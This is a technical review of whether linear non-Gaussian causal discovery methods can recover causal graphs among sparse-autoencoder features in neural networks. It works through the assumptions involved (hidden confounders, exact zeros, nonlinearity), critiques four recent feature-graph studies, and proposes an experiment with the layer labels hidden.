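The effect of X on Y is therefore either 0.5 or 0.8. In *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding*, Schkoda, Robeva and Drton (2024) explain that a pair with ℓ hidden common causes allows ℓ + 1 possible mixing matrices, and that these counts multiply across a graph. If 20 features each had one such hidden variable, there would be about a million combinations. Salehkaleybar and colleagues prove that the effects are unique if no hidden variable affects, directly or indirectly, exactly the same set of observed variables as some observed variable does, counting that observed variable as part of its own set. For features from different layers, a patching experiment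 on X could directly distinguish 0.5 from 0.8.

Salehkaleybar and colleagues tested the method on two observed variables with 1,000 observations. It found the causal path from one variable to the other when they also shared a hidden cause, and correctly found no path when they shared only the hidden cause. They also tried random graphs of 6, 8 and 10 variables with half the variables hidden, so the largest had five observed variables. Errors were fairly low in large samples but increased with the number of variables.

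Overcomplete ICA is harder to compute than ordinary ICA, and algorithms for it often end in a local optimum. Tramontano, Drton and Etesami (2024) point out in *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models under General Confounding* that the only algorithms with theoretical guarantees assume a particular family of distributions for the sources.

### Counting hidden causes with cumulants

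Schkoda and colleagues avoid overcomplete ICA by generalising the check on ratios above. For variables 1 and 2, write c₁₁₂ for the joint cumulant with variable 1 in two places and variable 2 in one, and so on. Consider

| First column | Second column |
|---|---|
| c₁₁ | c₁₂ |
| c₁₁₁ | c₁₁₂ |
| c₁₁₂ | c₁₂₂ |

If variable 1 causes variable 2 with strength b and nothing hidden influences both, the second column is b times the first, so the matrix has rank 1. The matrix for the opposite direction generally has rank 2. Each hidden common cause raises both ranks by one, provided the matrices are large enough. If only hidden causes connect the variables, the ranks are equal and the method draws no arrow between them. The method therefore tries zero hidden causes, then one, then two, and so on, until a matrix has a low enough rank.

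Larger matrices need cumulants of higher order:

| Hidden common causes of the pair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest order needed | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 16 |

Hidden causes are a serious obstacle for network features. Every unlisted earlier feature that reaches both members of a pair by separate paths counts as one, and there could easily be hundreds. The sampling error of a cumulant of order k depends on moments up to order 2k. Ten hidden causes require a cumulant of order 16, so the error depends on moments up to the 32nd.

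For more than two variables, Schkoda and colleagues find a variable without observed causes, subtract its influence and that of its hidden causes from the cumulants, and repeat. In simulations on six small graphs, this method was about as accurate as overcomplete ICA given the true number of hidden variables. Accuracy fell as the graphs grew, because errors accumulated from round to round. The method also requires that, at each step, each hidden cause of the current variable have a different observed child among the remaining variables.

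*Learning Sparsest Linear Causal DAGs with Latent Confounders via Higher-Order Cumulants* (Cai and Hara, 2026) removes this last restriction. Its method looks for the graph with the fewest arrows that fits the data. This graph is unique unless the coefficients take special values, and a denser graph could produce the same data only if its coefficients were finely tuned. After each round, the method subtracts the current variable's influence from the observations and recomputes the cumulants, instead of passing on estimated cumulants with their errors.

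The tests of this method used three small graphs, between 1,000 and a million observations, and a cap of two or four hidden causes per pair. Accuracy improved steadily with sample size. A version that was given the true ancestor relations and numbers of hidden causes did much better when the graph was sparse or the sample small, so estimating those quantities is one of the method's weaker steps.

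Cai and Hara also analysed four proteins from 7,467 measurements of human immune cells, leaving out two other proteins that influence them. Their method recovered the accepted graph among the four with one extra arrow, but found too many arrows from hidden variables. RCD, a more conservative method that leaves the direction open when it detects a hidden common cause, returned no directed arrows. Features in the same layer have no true arrows between them, so RCD's conservatism would be an advantage there.

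All these methods assume that hidden variables act linearly, which omitted parts of a network often don't. Tramontano and colleagues allow the hidden influences to take any form, but they assume that the graph is known and ask which coefficients the data then determine. Their simplest example is a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ in which something hidden influences both X₂ and X₃. The effect of X₂ on X₃ is

Cov(X₁, X₃) / Cov(X₁, X₂)

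because X₁ affects X₃ only through X₂ and has no part in the hidden influence. Economists call X₁ an instrumental variable.

In a general graph, the coefficients of the arrows into a variable solve a set of linear equations, with one unknown for each direct cause. An ancestor supplies an equation if either it or a variable that shares a hidden cause with it has no hidden cause in common with the effect. In the example, X₁ supplies one equation for one unknown. Adding an arrow from X₁ to X₃ makes two unknowns with still only one equation, so the effects are no longer identifiable. The residual stream makes such an arrow likely in a transformer, since layer 12 can read what layer 3 wrote directly rather than through layer 6. An analyst would need evidence that the arrow is absent, and patching is the obvious way to get it.

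### Features that are exactly zero

An SAE's encoder usually ends in a function that produces exact zeros. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. Features with these zeros can't follow a linear model with independent disturbances, except in special cases.

To see why, suppose y = bx + e, where x takes a continuous range of values when it is on and y is sometimes exactly zero at each of those values. Whenever y is zero, e equals −bx. If e is independent of x and b is not zero, e must take every value in a continuous range with positive probability. No distribution can do that, so b must be zero. The same is true if the equation includes a constant. So if x causes y in this model, y can't stay off across a range of strengths of x, but SAE features routinely do.

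Yu, Drton and Shojaie (2020), in *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data*, propose a model for this kind of data. They developed it for measurements of gene activity in single cells, where many genes read zero in a given cell. Each variable has two equations. With a single cause x, the probability p that y is nonzero might follow

log(p/(1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁·[x ≠ 0] + c₂x

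where the bracket is 1 if x is on and 0 if it is off. When y is nonzero, it has a Gaussian distribution whose mean may depend on x in a similar way and whose variance is constant. This is a hurdle model, so called because y must first clear the hurdle of being nonzero. The general version allows several causes, powers and products.

The graph is identifiable if the first equation of every variable contains, for each direct cause, at least one term in that cause's value alone. In the example, this means that c₂ isn't zero, so the chance that y fires depends on how strong x is and not only on whether x is on. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For two or three variables, Yu and colleagues show that it is also enough for x to influence the average strength of y.

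If only a feature's presence matters, and not its strength, the causal direction between two features can't be identified. Two on/off features x and y produce a two-by-two table of frequencies, and both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) can reproduce any such table. Before fitting a hurdle graph to SAE features, one could therefore check whether the strength of one feature helps predict another once the first feature's presence is known.

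Yu and colleagues simulated graphs with 5 and 9 variables, each nonzero about half the time. An exhaustive search almost always found the exact graph in large samples when the equations had the right form. The exhaustive search is practical for at least 15 variables. A greedy search scales further but may need more data for dense graphs. For their real data, they kept only the 61 of 80 genes that were nonzero in at least 5% of cells and zero in at least 5%. This filter would remove any SAE feature that fires on 1% of tokens.

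The Gaussian part of the model may fit SAE features less well too. The nonzero gene measurements averaged 18.5 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so it hardly mattered that they can't be negative. An SAE feature may often be only just above zero, which cuts off one side of the distribution. The model also assumes no hidden common causes, so it could orient an arrow between two features of the same layer with high confidence when no such arrow exists.

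### Competition and rescaling

TopK also creates dependence between features, because it limits how many can be on at once. If exactly K features are on at every token, the on/off values of all the features always add up to K, so any one value is an exact function of the others. The effect on any single pair is very small. With M interchangeable features, the limit creates a correlation of −1/(M − 1) between any two on/off values, which is about −0.00006 for a dictionary of 16,000. The effect is larger for features that are often close to the cut-off on the same tokens, where one may regularly displace another. This dependence comes from how the SAE describes the activation vector and may not correspond to anything in the network itself.

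Layer normalisation, by contrast, is part of the network. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the stream to a roughly fixed length (some versions also subtract the mean first). If features f₁ and f₂ lie along perpendicular directions and the rest of the vector has length R, the next layer's reading of f₁ is proportional to

f₁ / √(f₁² + f₂² + R²)

With f₁ = 5 and R = 10, the reading of f₁ is 0.45 when f₂ is 0 and 0.33 when f₂ is 10. So f₂ reduces the reading by a quarter, even though the two features' directions don't overlap. This effect is real and patching would detect it, but it isn't linear. In principle it connects every feature to every later reading, though it is small if no single feature contributes much to the vector's length.

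Rescaling also creates dependence without correlation. Let x = su and y = sv, where u and v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is a positive scale that varies from token to token. The covariance of x and y is zero, but cum(x,x,y,y) equals the variance of s², which is 0.25 if s² is 0.5 on half of the tokens and 1.5 on the other half. Both features tend to be large on the same tokens, and a test of independence will detect this. If the scale affects thousands of features at once, this common dependence may hide the smaller differences that DirectLiNGAM uses to infer the causal order. Recording features after the normalisation, as the next layer reads them, can reduce the problem, but every arrow from earlier features then includes the normalisation.

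### Multiplication and additive noise

An attention layer computes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens' features, so attention multiplies features by one another. As an extreme case, let z = fg, where f and g are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then z is uncorrelated with both, and a linear regression gives each a coefficient of zero. LiNGAM would draw no arrows, although flipping either f or g alone always flips z.

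With on/off features, the result looks more reasonable but is still misleading. If z is on exactly when both f and g are on, and f and g are independent and each on for 10% of tokens, regressing z on f and g gives each a slope of 0.1. The actual effect of f is 1 when g is on and 0 when g is off, so the slope is an average that is wrong for every individual token.

LiNGAM performs poorly on such relations, as *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* notes. The usual extension is the nonlinear additive-noise model,

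xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ) + eᵢ

in which fᵢ can be any suitably smooth function and the disturbances are still independent. As in LiNGAM, the residual is independent of the cause in the correct direction and generally not in the wrong one, apart from special cases such as the linear Gaussian one. The link between likelihood and independence also carries over to any number of variables, according to *Causal discovery and inference*: the graph with the highest likelihood is the one whose estimated disturbances are least dependent, provided one estimates their distributions from the data instead of assuming that they are Gaussian.

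An additive-noise model could describe a curved relation between two features, as long as omitted influences are added on and are independent of the listed causes. Exact zeros and multiplication do not fit this form. The argument about zeros holds for any continuous function f in place of bx. If y can be exactly zero across a range of x, then f must be constant over that range. A threshold acts after the noise has been added, as in y = max(0, f(x) + e). Post-nonlinear models also apply a function after the noise, but their standard form requires that function to be invertible, and a ReLU is not invertible because it maps all negative numbers to zero.

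Omitting a factor from a product makes the spread of the noise depend on the observed factor. Suppose z = fg, where f and g are independent and the analyst observes only f. Then the mean of z given f is f times the mean of g, and the standard deviation of z given f is proportional to |f|. This is a location-scale noise model.

An analyst can also keep the equations linear by fixing the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values for one prompt. The output of each attention layer is then a linear function of the residual stream. The analyst can calculate the coefficients from the network's weights without statistical estimation, so LiNGAM is not needed. These coefficients apply only to that prompt and omit any effect that a feature has through the attention weights or the scales.

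The following table summarises how far each assumption holds for features of one layer and for features of different layers, and which repair is available:

| Assumption | Within a layer | Across layers | Available repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles | Holds, since there are no arrows | Holds, except in pooled data from text the model wrote | Separate variables for separate tokens |
| Every disturbance varies | Fails for linear readings once they outnumber the dimensions | Fails if the analyst lists every cause | Models with shared sources (tested on 5 to 10 variables) |
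| Independent disturbances, no hidden common causes | Fails, because features read the same state | Fails unless the omitted features are unrelated to the listed ones | Latent-variable LiNGAM, by overcomplete ICA or cumulants (a handful of variables) |
| No exact zeros | Fails for most SAE outputs | Fails for most SAE outputs | Hurdle models (exhaustive search for about 15 variables), or linear readings without a cut-off |
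| Linear effects | No effects to model, but TopK and rescaling create dependence | Holds along the residual stream, fails through MLPs, attention weights and normalisation | Additive-noise or location-scale models, or fixed attention weights and scales for one prompt |

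## Feature graphs learned from activations and how they were checked

No published study appears to have run LiNGAM itself on the features of a neural network. Several groups have fitted other directed graphs to features, and one used a non-Gaussian noise model that is close to LiNGAM. Four such studies from 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they determine the direction of each arrow: one uses a least-squares score, one the order of the layers, one the order of the tokens combined with Laplace noise, and one tests of independence. Unlike in many fields, researchers can test each arrow in a network by experiment, so it is fair to ask whether each study did.

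### Interventions as the yardstick

To experiment on SAE features, researchers first write the activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c + ε

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder column, c is a constant offset and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. Because ε stays in the sum, h keeps its original value and the network's output does not change. Researchers can then change a single fᵢ and rerun the later layers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses this approach, with gradients as an approximation that needs less compute, to find the features that influence a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues built their feature circuits in a similar way.

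The usual test of such a circuit switches off every feature outside it. If m is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the features are off. If m is 5 for the full network, 1 with everything off and 4.2 with only the circuit on, the faithfulness is 0.8. Completeness applies the same formula to the features outside the circuit, and should be close to 0. Both numbers judge a set of features. They are weak evidence about the arrows between those features, because one could redraw every arrow without changing which features are on.

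Correlation alone is a poor guide to which features affect a model's output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and looked at prompts such as "the men in the park". When they removed the features for plural nouns from the subject, the model switched to singular verbs. But they also found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb. A graph learned from co-occurrence could easily show all of them as causes. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) likewise reports that features that correlate with a meaningful concept may have no causal effect.

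Self-repair complicates interventions. McGrath and colleagues used factual-recall prompts to measure the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is measured by translating the layer's output directly into a score for the model's highest-scoring next token. The total effect is the change in the final score when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of their input.

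After the ablation, later attention layers partly made up for the loss, and later MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 4 to the score. If, after its ablation, later attention layers add 2.5 more and the MLPs subtract 1 less, the measured drop is only 0.5.

Self-repair can also make an accurate observational graph disagree with an accurate experiment. If a backup component stays near zero whenever the main component works, its recorded activations barely vary, so no method can find the arrow between the two from those recordings, but an ablation can reveal it. For a fair comparison, the experiment should therefore use values that occur in normal text. It should also measure direct effects, with the other paths held fixed, because LiNGAM's coefficients are direct effects.

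The causal circuits used to check a learned graph don't have to come from SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace causal circuits through the neurons directly, which avoids SAE reconstruction error.

### A score computed inside the fitted graph

Meherab and colleagues wanted to know which features drive others when GPT-2 Medium reads a reasoning question. They took 300 questions each from ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They averaged the layer-12 residual stream over each question's tokens, then trained a small SAE on these averages, with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are on per question. They fitted a linear graph to the 64 most frequent features by least squares, with sparsity and acyclicity penalties. They specify no noise distribution, and the least-squares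 loss makes the arrows depend on the features' variances. The graphs have 226 to 260 arrows.

This is little data for estimating so many arrows. The average feature is active on about 15 of the 300 questions, and even the 64 most frequent features average at most 61 questions.

The graphs may also contain cycles. The paper uses the acyclicity function from NOTEARS, although it attributes the function to DAGMA, and treats the final value of about 0.0005 as zero. A pair of opposite arrows with weights of 0.15 each would produce that value, as would 80 such pairs with weights of 0.05. All of these would count as arrows in the paper's main test, which includes any weight above 0.01.

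That main test is the Causal Fidelity Score. It compares 20 features with many outgoing arrows against 20 random features, and asks how much "ablating" each one changes the features downstream. But the ablation takes place in the data table. Meherab and colleagues set a feature's column to zero and recompute the predictions of the fitted model. The fitted model predicts feature j as the sum of all cᵢWᵢⱼ, where cᵢ is the value of feature i and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j, so the only thing that changes is the missing term cᵢWᵢⱼ. The paper's fifth equation then reduces to

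effect of i = (sum of feature i's values over the questions) × (average weight of the arrows that leave i)

The score is the average ratio of a chosen feature's effect to a random feature's effect, with any ratio above 10 counted as 10, and it is calculated without running GPT-2. It was 5.65 for the features with the most outgoing arrows, 3.38 for features chosen by variance, 2.48 for features chosen by activation size, and 1.03 for random features.

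The cap of 10 strongly affects the score. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001, so the ratio usually hits the cap. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that this happens often and therefore call their score a lower bound. But these capped ratios can also inflate the score. If 52% of the pairs hit the cap and the chosen features had no advantage in the other 48%, the score would still be 5.65.

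The random baseline is also puzzling. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows, about a quarter of random feature pairs would hit the cap. That alone would bring the average to 2.5, well above 1.03.

Removing the acyclicity penalty lowered the score to about 4.2. Meherab and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But the score may have dropped only because, without the penalty, more features have outgoing arrows and fewer pairs hit the cap. They also attribute the highest score, on LogiQA, to that dataset's cleaner deductive structure. Yet their chart of prompt lengths shows the LogiQA prompts as almost empty, because the passages are in a separate field.

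So the score shows that features with many outgoing arrows in the fitted matrix also have a large outgoing effect in that matrix. A graph with every arrow reversed could score about as well. Rerunning GPT-2 wouldn't validate the arrows, because all 64 features come from one layer and so can't influence one another. Switching a feature off in GPT-2 and measuring features of later layers would test a different graph.

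### Directions taken from the layer order

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, take the direction of arrows from the order of computation instead of estimating it. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses the lasso to regress later components on earlier ones, so the data are used only to estimate which arrows from earlier to later components exist. They point out that variances can't determine the order of the variables when that order is fixed before optimisation.

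They state explicitly that they don't claim identifiability. Since a forward pass is deterministic, they interpret the residual as the error of a linear approximation. They don't assume that it is independent of the causes or non-Gaussian, and they warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They hope to recover a "dependency skeleton", meaning which components influence which others.

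This is more careful than most of the literature, but a skeleton in that sense is still a causal claim. Yin and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the graph conservative by filtering out weak dependencies, but it doesn't remove strong dependencies that come from a shared cause.

They checked the skeleton against the known circuits in InterpBench, a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers. They used its 16 main synthetic cases and one realistic task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. They compared the skeleton with the results of two gradient-based versions of patching. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much patching each edge would change the output, and EAP-ig refines this estimate using gradients at several points between the normal and the altered input.

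| | EAP | EAP-ig | CircuitLasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean structural Hamming distance, all 17 cases | 3.61 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| Mean running time | 33.7 s | 49.1 s | 16.3 s |
| False arrows per synthetic case | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Missed arrows per synthetic case | 2.23 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Precision on synthetic cases | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Recall on synthetic cases | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and takes a third of the time, but the test circuits are tiny. The 16 synthetic cases have 53 true arrows in total, and nine of the cases have only two. CircuitLasso's average distance from the true graph is 2.3, compared with 3.3 for a graph with no arrows, so the method removes about one error per case. It found none of the true arrows in four cases, and EAP-ig found none in one.

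The averages also imply that the distance on the realistic task was about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig and about 12 for plain EAP, which the paper doesn't emphasise. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso lowered the overall mean distance to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

Even so, this is the best evidence in the four studies that recorded activations alone can reveal which parts of a network influence each other. It doesn't show whether they can also reveal the direction of influence, because every method was given the order beforehand.

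Yin and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had labeled acceptable or unacceptable. They averaged each sentence's SAE features over its tokens and regressed the 32,768 features of each layer on those of the layer before, which allows about a billion arrows per pair of layers. They traced arrows backwards from features that predict the linguists' labels. Some chains look sensible. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" has counterparts in each of layers 8 to 12.

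The paper also reports arrows that don't look sensible. One runs from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 feature for "-self". Yin and colleagues call it spurious and suspect that the two features just occur in the same sentences. One of their example sentences is "He said that himself was hungry". The arrow is impossible in that sentence, because "hungry" comes after "himself" and later tokens can't influence earlier ones. Averaging over the tokens removed the information about word order that would have excluded the arrow.

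They also call an arrow from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 "anti-causal", since people get hungry before they eat. This objection applies to the world graph. In the computation graph, an eating feature in layer 8 could still contribute to a hunger feature in layer 9, and only patching can show whether it does.

The paper's other checks vary in strength. Switching off features in GPT-2 itself gave faithfulness and completeness similar to those of an intervention-based method. But to check individual arrows, Yin and colleagues set coefficients to zero in their own regression, which has the same weakness as the ablation in the Causal Fidelity Score. The traced circuits also start from a weak final regression. It predicted the linguists' verdict on 72.8% of the test sentences, compared with 69.1% for a version with a penalty strong enough to shrink nearly all the coefficients to zero.

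### Word order and Laplace noise

The study closest to LiNGAM is by Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They model how the features of one layer develop from token to token. The activation vector at token t is a linear mixture of hidden features zₜ, and the features follow

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + eₜ

The B matrices contain time-delayed relations from features at earlier tokens. M contains relations within the same token and must be acyclic. The disturbances eₜ are independent across features and tokens. Without the B terms, the model is the LiNGAM equation applied to hidden variables. An autoencoder learns the features together with B and M. Its loss combines the reconstruction error, the sum of the absolute disturbances, and a sparsity penalty on B and M.

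The sum of absolute disturbances corresponds to Laplace noise. Earlier methods used a sum of squares, which corresponds to Gaussian noise. Song and colleagues explain in a footnote that they changed it because, in a linear model, a Gaussian density with equal variances is unchanged by rotation. For example, rotating two disturbances with values 1 and 0 by 45° gives 0.71 and 0.71. The sum of squares is still 1, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so a Laplace loss can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones.

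The paper's identifiability theorem instead requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere and sparse relations between the features. The features two tokens back must also change the shape of the log density in enough different ways. To identify the directions of links within a token, the theorem also requires that two linked features not have identical sets of causes among the earlier tokens.

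A small example shows why the last condition helps. Suppose that x and y are features of the same token and that an earlier feature p directly influences only x. If x causes y, the graph is the chain p → x → y, and p correlates with y. If y causes x, the graph is the collider p → x ← y, and p is independent of y. Knowing p therefore lets us distinguish two graphs that would otherwise be Markov equivalent, without using the shape of the noise distribution.

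Non-Gaussian noise matters to the theorem only indirectly, through the variability condition. With linear relations and Gaussian noise, that condition fails because the log density is quadratic, so its second derivatives are constant and its third derivatives are zero. Laplace noise doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Its density has a kink at zero, so it isn't smooth, and on either side of the kink the log density is a straight line, whose second derivative is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the noise model that the method uses. The footnote gives a better justification for that choice.

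The loss also depends on the scale of the features, as least squares does, because it adds up absolute disturbances without taking logarithms. The theorem doesn't address this problem. For two Gaussian features, the loss is always lower when the less variable one is treated as the cause. The Laplace score of Chaudhuri and colleagues avoids this dependence on scale by taking logarithms.

In simulations with Laplace noise, the method recovered both B and M almost exactly when there were three hidden variables and about 51 million samples. With up to 1,024 variables, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, whereas a more general method ran out of memory beyond 200 variables. This larger test measured how well the method recovered the features, not the arrows.

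To test the method on real activations, Song and colleagues used texts with an obvious pattern, such as court rulings in which "APPEALS" comes early and "AFFIRMED" late. They divided the coefficient of the expected relation by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. This ratio was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML and 2.66 for emails, compared with less than 1 for regressions on ordinary SAE features. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because a sparsity penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises the ratio even if the relation itself is no stronger.

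The main application studied 3,072 features in Pythia-160M over 50 million tokens, with delays of up to 20 tokens. The time-delayed relations are plausible. For example, one leads from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. Song and colleagues judged the relations by their coefficients and by reading the tokens on which the features fire, and didn't intervene on the model.

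An intervention would probably have shown no effect at that layer. A layer's state at one token depends on the previous layer's state at that token and earlier ones, so when the model reads a fixed text, changing a layer 8 feature at one token can't alter any layer 8 feature at a later token. The relation between "appeals" and "affirmed" is a regularity of legal documents, and word order is good evidence for the direction of that regularity.

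The same-token relations are less convincing, for three reasons:

- All eight that the paper lists run from the feature with the higher index number to the one with the lower. If directions had nothing to do with numbering, this would happen about once in 128 times. Of the 17 time-delayed relations, 12 run one way and 5 the other. The likely explanation is that the program only allowed same-token arrows in one numerical direction, as it did in the three-variable simulation. This isn't fatal, because training also decides which feature gets which number and could in principle put the causes first. But it makes the directions hard to trust until someone retrains the model from another random start and gets the same ones.

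- The choice of the next token is a single random event that affects thousands of features together. The token "March" can switch on both a feature for months and a feature for full dates. The paper lists an arrow from the first to the second, with a coefficient of 0.02, but the token itself is an obvious common cause, and the disturbances of the two features are then not independent.

- Some of the features have no stable meaning. Feature 2592 stands for court locations in one example, and for the words "research", "magazine" and "module" in others.

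### Independence tests in an image generator

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. They trained one SAE each for an early step (when the image is still mostly noise), a middle step and a late step. For 10,000 image captions, they recorded which features were among the ten strongest in a table of zeros and ones, then ran PC on the table. In the resulting graph for a picture of a cat, an early feature covers the whole face, a middle one the centre of the face, and late ones the eyes and the mouth.

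The theory behind this treats a whole as an effect of its parts. A bicycle exists only if wheels, frame and handlebars are in the right arrangement, so the arrows run from the parts to the bicycle. Kong and colleagues prove that one can identify such concepts one by one if the graph is sparse enough that, for every part, some group of wholes has only that part in common. They call this condition causal minimality.

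The theorem assumes continuous concepts with smooth densities, but the experiment reduces features to zeros and ones. This discards how strongly each feature activates, and on/off values alone aren't enough to determine the causal direction between two features, though PC can still orient colliders.

It is also unclear which way the arrows should point, because the theory and the generator give opposite directions. In the theory, the eyes are a cause of the face, but in the generator the face feature comes many steps before the eye feature, so any influence inside the network must run from face to eyes.

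An image generator suits causal discovery better than a language model does in one respect. The sampling procedure that Kong and colleagues chose adds fresh random noise between steps, so later features aren't exact functions of earlier ones. This avoids the problems that exact relations cause for PC. It would help LiNGAM less, because such samplers add Gaussian noise, although the features computed from it needn't be Gaussian.

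Kong and colleagues intervened on the real network. Strengthening the face feature changed the whole face, while strengthening the eye feature changed mainly the eyes. They also generated images from 10,000 captions with the strongest feature switched off at a single early, middle or late step. On a scale of perceptual difference where 0 means identical, the images changed by 0.220 for the early step, 0.020 for the middle one and 0.002 for the late one. They interpret this as support for a hierarchy of concepts. But an early change has many more steps in which to grow, so one would expect this pattern even without a hierarchy.

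They could also suppress nudity, reducing its frequency from 98.7% to 0.7% on one set of adversarial prompts. A competing method, ConceptSteer, reduced it to 2.0%, so most of that reduction doesn't require the graph.

All of these interventions test single features. Testing an arrow would mean switching off the early face feature and checking whether the features it points to weaken more than comparable features it doesn't point to. This experiment would need no new tools and would be more informative about the graph than any benchmark in the paper.

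| Work | Noise model | Where the directions come from | Test of individual arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meherab and colleagues | none stated, least squares | the loss and an acyclicity penalty | only inside the fitted graph |
| Yin and colleagues | none, residual treated as approximation error | order of computation | known circuits for components, only inside the regression for SAE features |
| Song and colleagues | Laplace | word order between tokens, the loss within a token | simulations and known text patterns |
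| Kong and colleagues | none | independence tests on binary features | none |

### A test with the layer labels hidden

A transformer is an unusually clean test for LiNGAM because the correct causal direction between two layers is known. A researcher could run LiNGAM on features from two adjacent layers, without layer labels, and count how many arrows point from the earlier layer to the later one.

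The best place to start is a single MLP, because the vector after it depends only on the vector before it at the same token:

h′ = h + MLP(h)

If an attention layer separated the two vectors, features of other tokens would act as hidden causes. Because nothing lies between the vectors, no later layer can compensate for an intervention before the effect is measured, so self-repair isn't a problem either.

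An experiment could use 100 linear readings of h and 100 of h′, which avoid the exact zeros of SAE outputs. Taking them at one random token from each of a million documents would make the observations nearly independent. The readings could be chosen from those for which patching shows a clear effect across the MLP, since unrelated features contain no information about causal direction. The analyst would then standardise the 200 columns, shuffle them and run DirectLiNGAM. At the speed Akinwande and Kolter report for their GPU version, the run would take less than two hours.

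DirectLiNGAM returns a causal order of all the variables. The simplest result to report is the share of the 10,000 early–late pairs that this order gets right, which is 50% on average for a random order. The pairs aren't independent, because one misplaced feature affects 100 of them. For p features from each side, the standard deviation of the share under a random order is

√( (2p + 1) / 12p² )

or about 4 percentage points for p = 100. A result of 55% would therefore mean little, while 65% would be hard to explain by chance. Among the arrows that remain after pruning, one can count how many run from early to late, and compare these with the direct effects from patching. Any arrow between two readings of the same vector is false.

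LiNGAM could put features from early layers first for an uninteresting reason. If kurtosis tends to fall from one layer to the next, sorting the features by kurtosis would also put the early ones first. The same applies to sorting by variance measured before standardisation, so LiNGAM would have to outperform both methods.

A bad result could come from too small a sample or from false assumptions. One way to tell which is to regress each late reading on the early ones, shuffle each early reading and each residual separately across the documents, and recompute the late readings from the shuffled values and the fitted coefficients. The rebuilt data have the same coefficients and the same distribution for each early reading and disturbance, but they satisfy LiNGAM's independence assumption. If DirectLiNGAM succeeds on the rebuilt data and fails on the originals, the failure comes from false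 assumptions.

LiNGAM could even do much worse than chance. Suppose an early reading is x = s + u, where s is a feature that is on for 1% of tokens and u is Gaussian interference, both with variance 1. If the MLP removes most of the interference, the late reading along the same direction might be y = s + 0.2u. After standardising both readings, the cumulant rule of Hyvärinen and Smith gives about −25, which strongly favours an arrow from y to x. The rule picks the cleaner signal as the cause, and here that is the later one. If features generally get cleaner from layer to layer, LiNGAM could get most of these arrows backwards, consistently across samples.

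A second version of the test could use InterpBench's transformers, whose circuits are already known, so patching would not be needed to establish the true arrows. Researchers could run LiNGAM without giving it the order of the components and compare the result with those circuits. The 16 synthetic cases have only 53 true arrows, so the estimate would be rough, but CircuitLasso's results on the same models would show how much of the error comes from having to find the direction.
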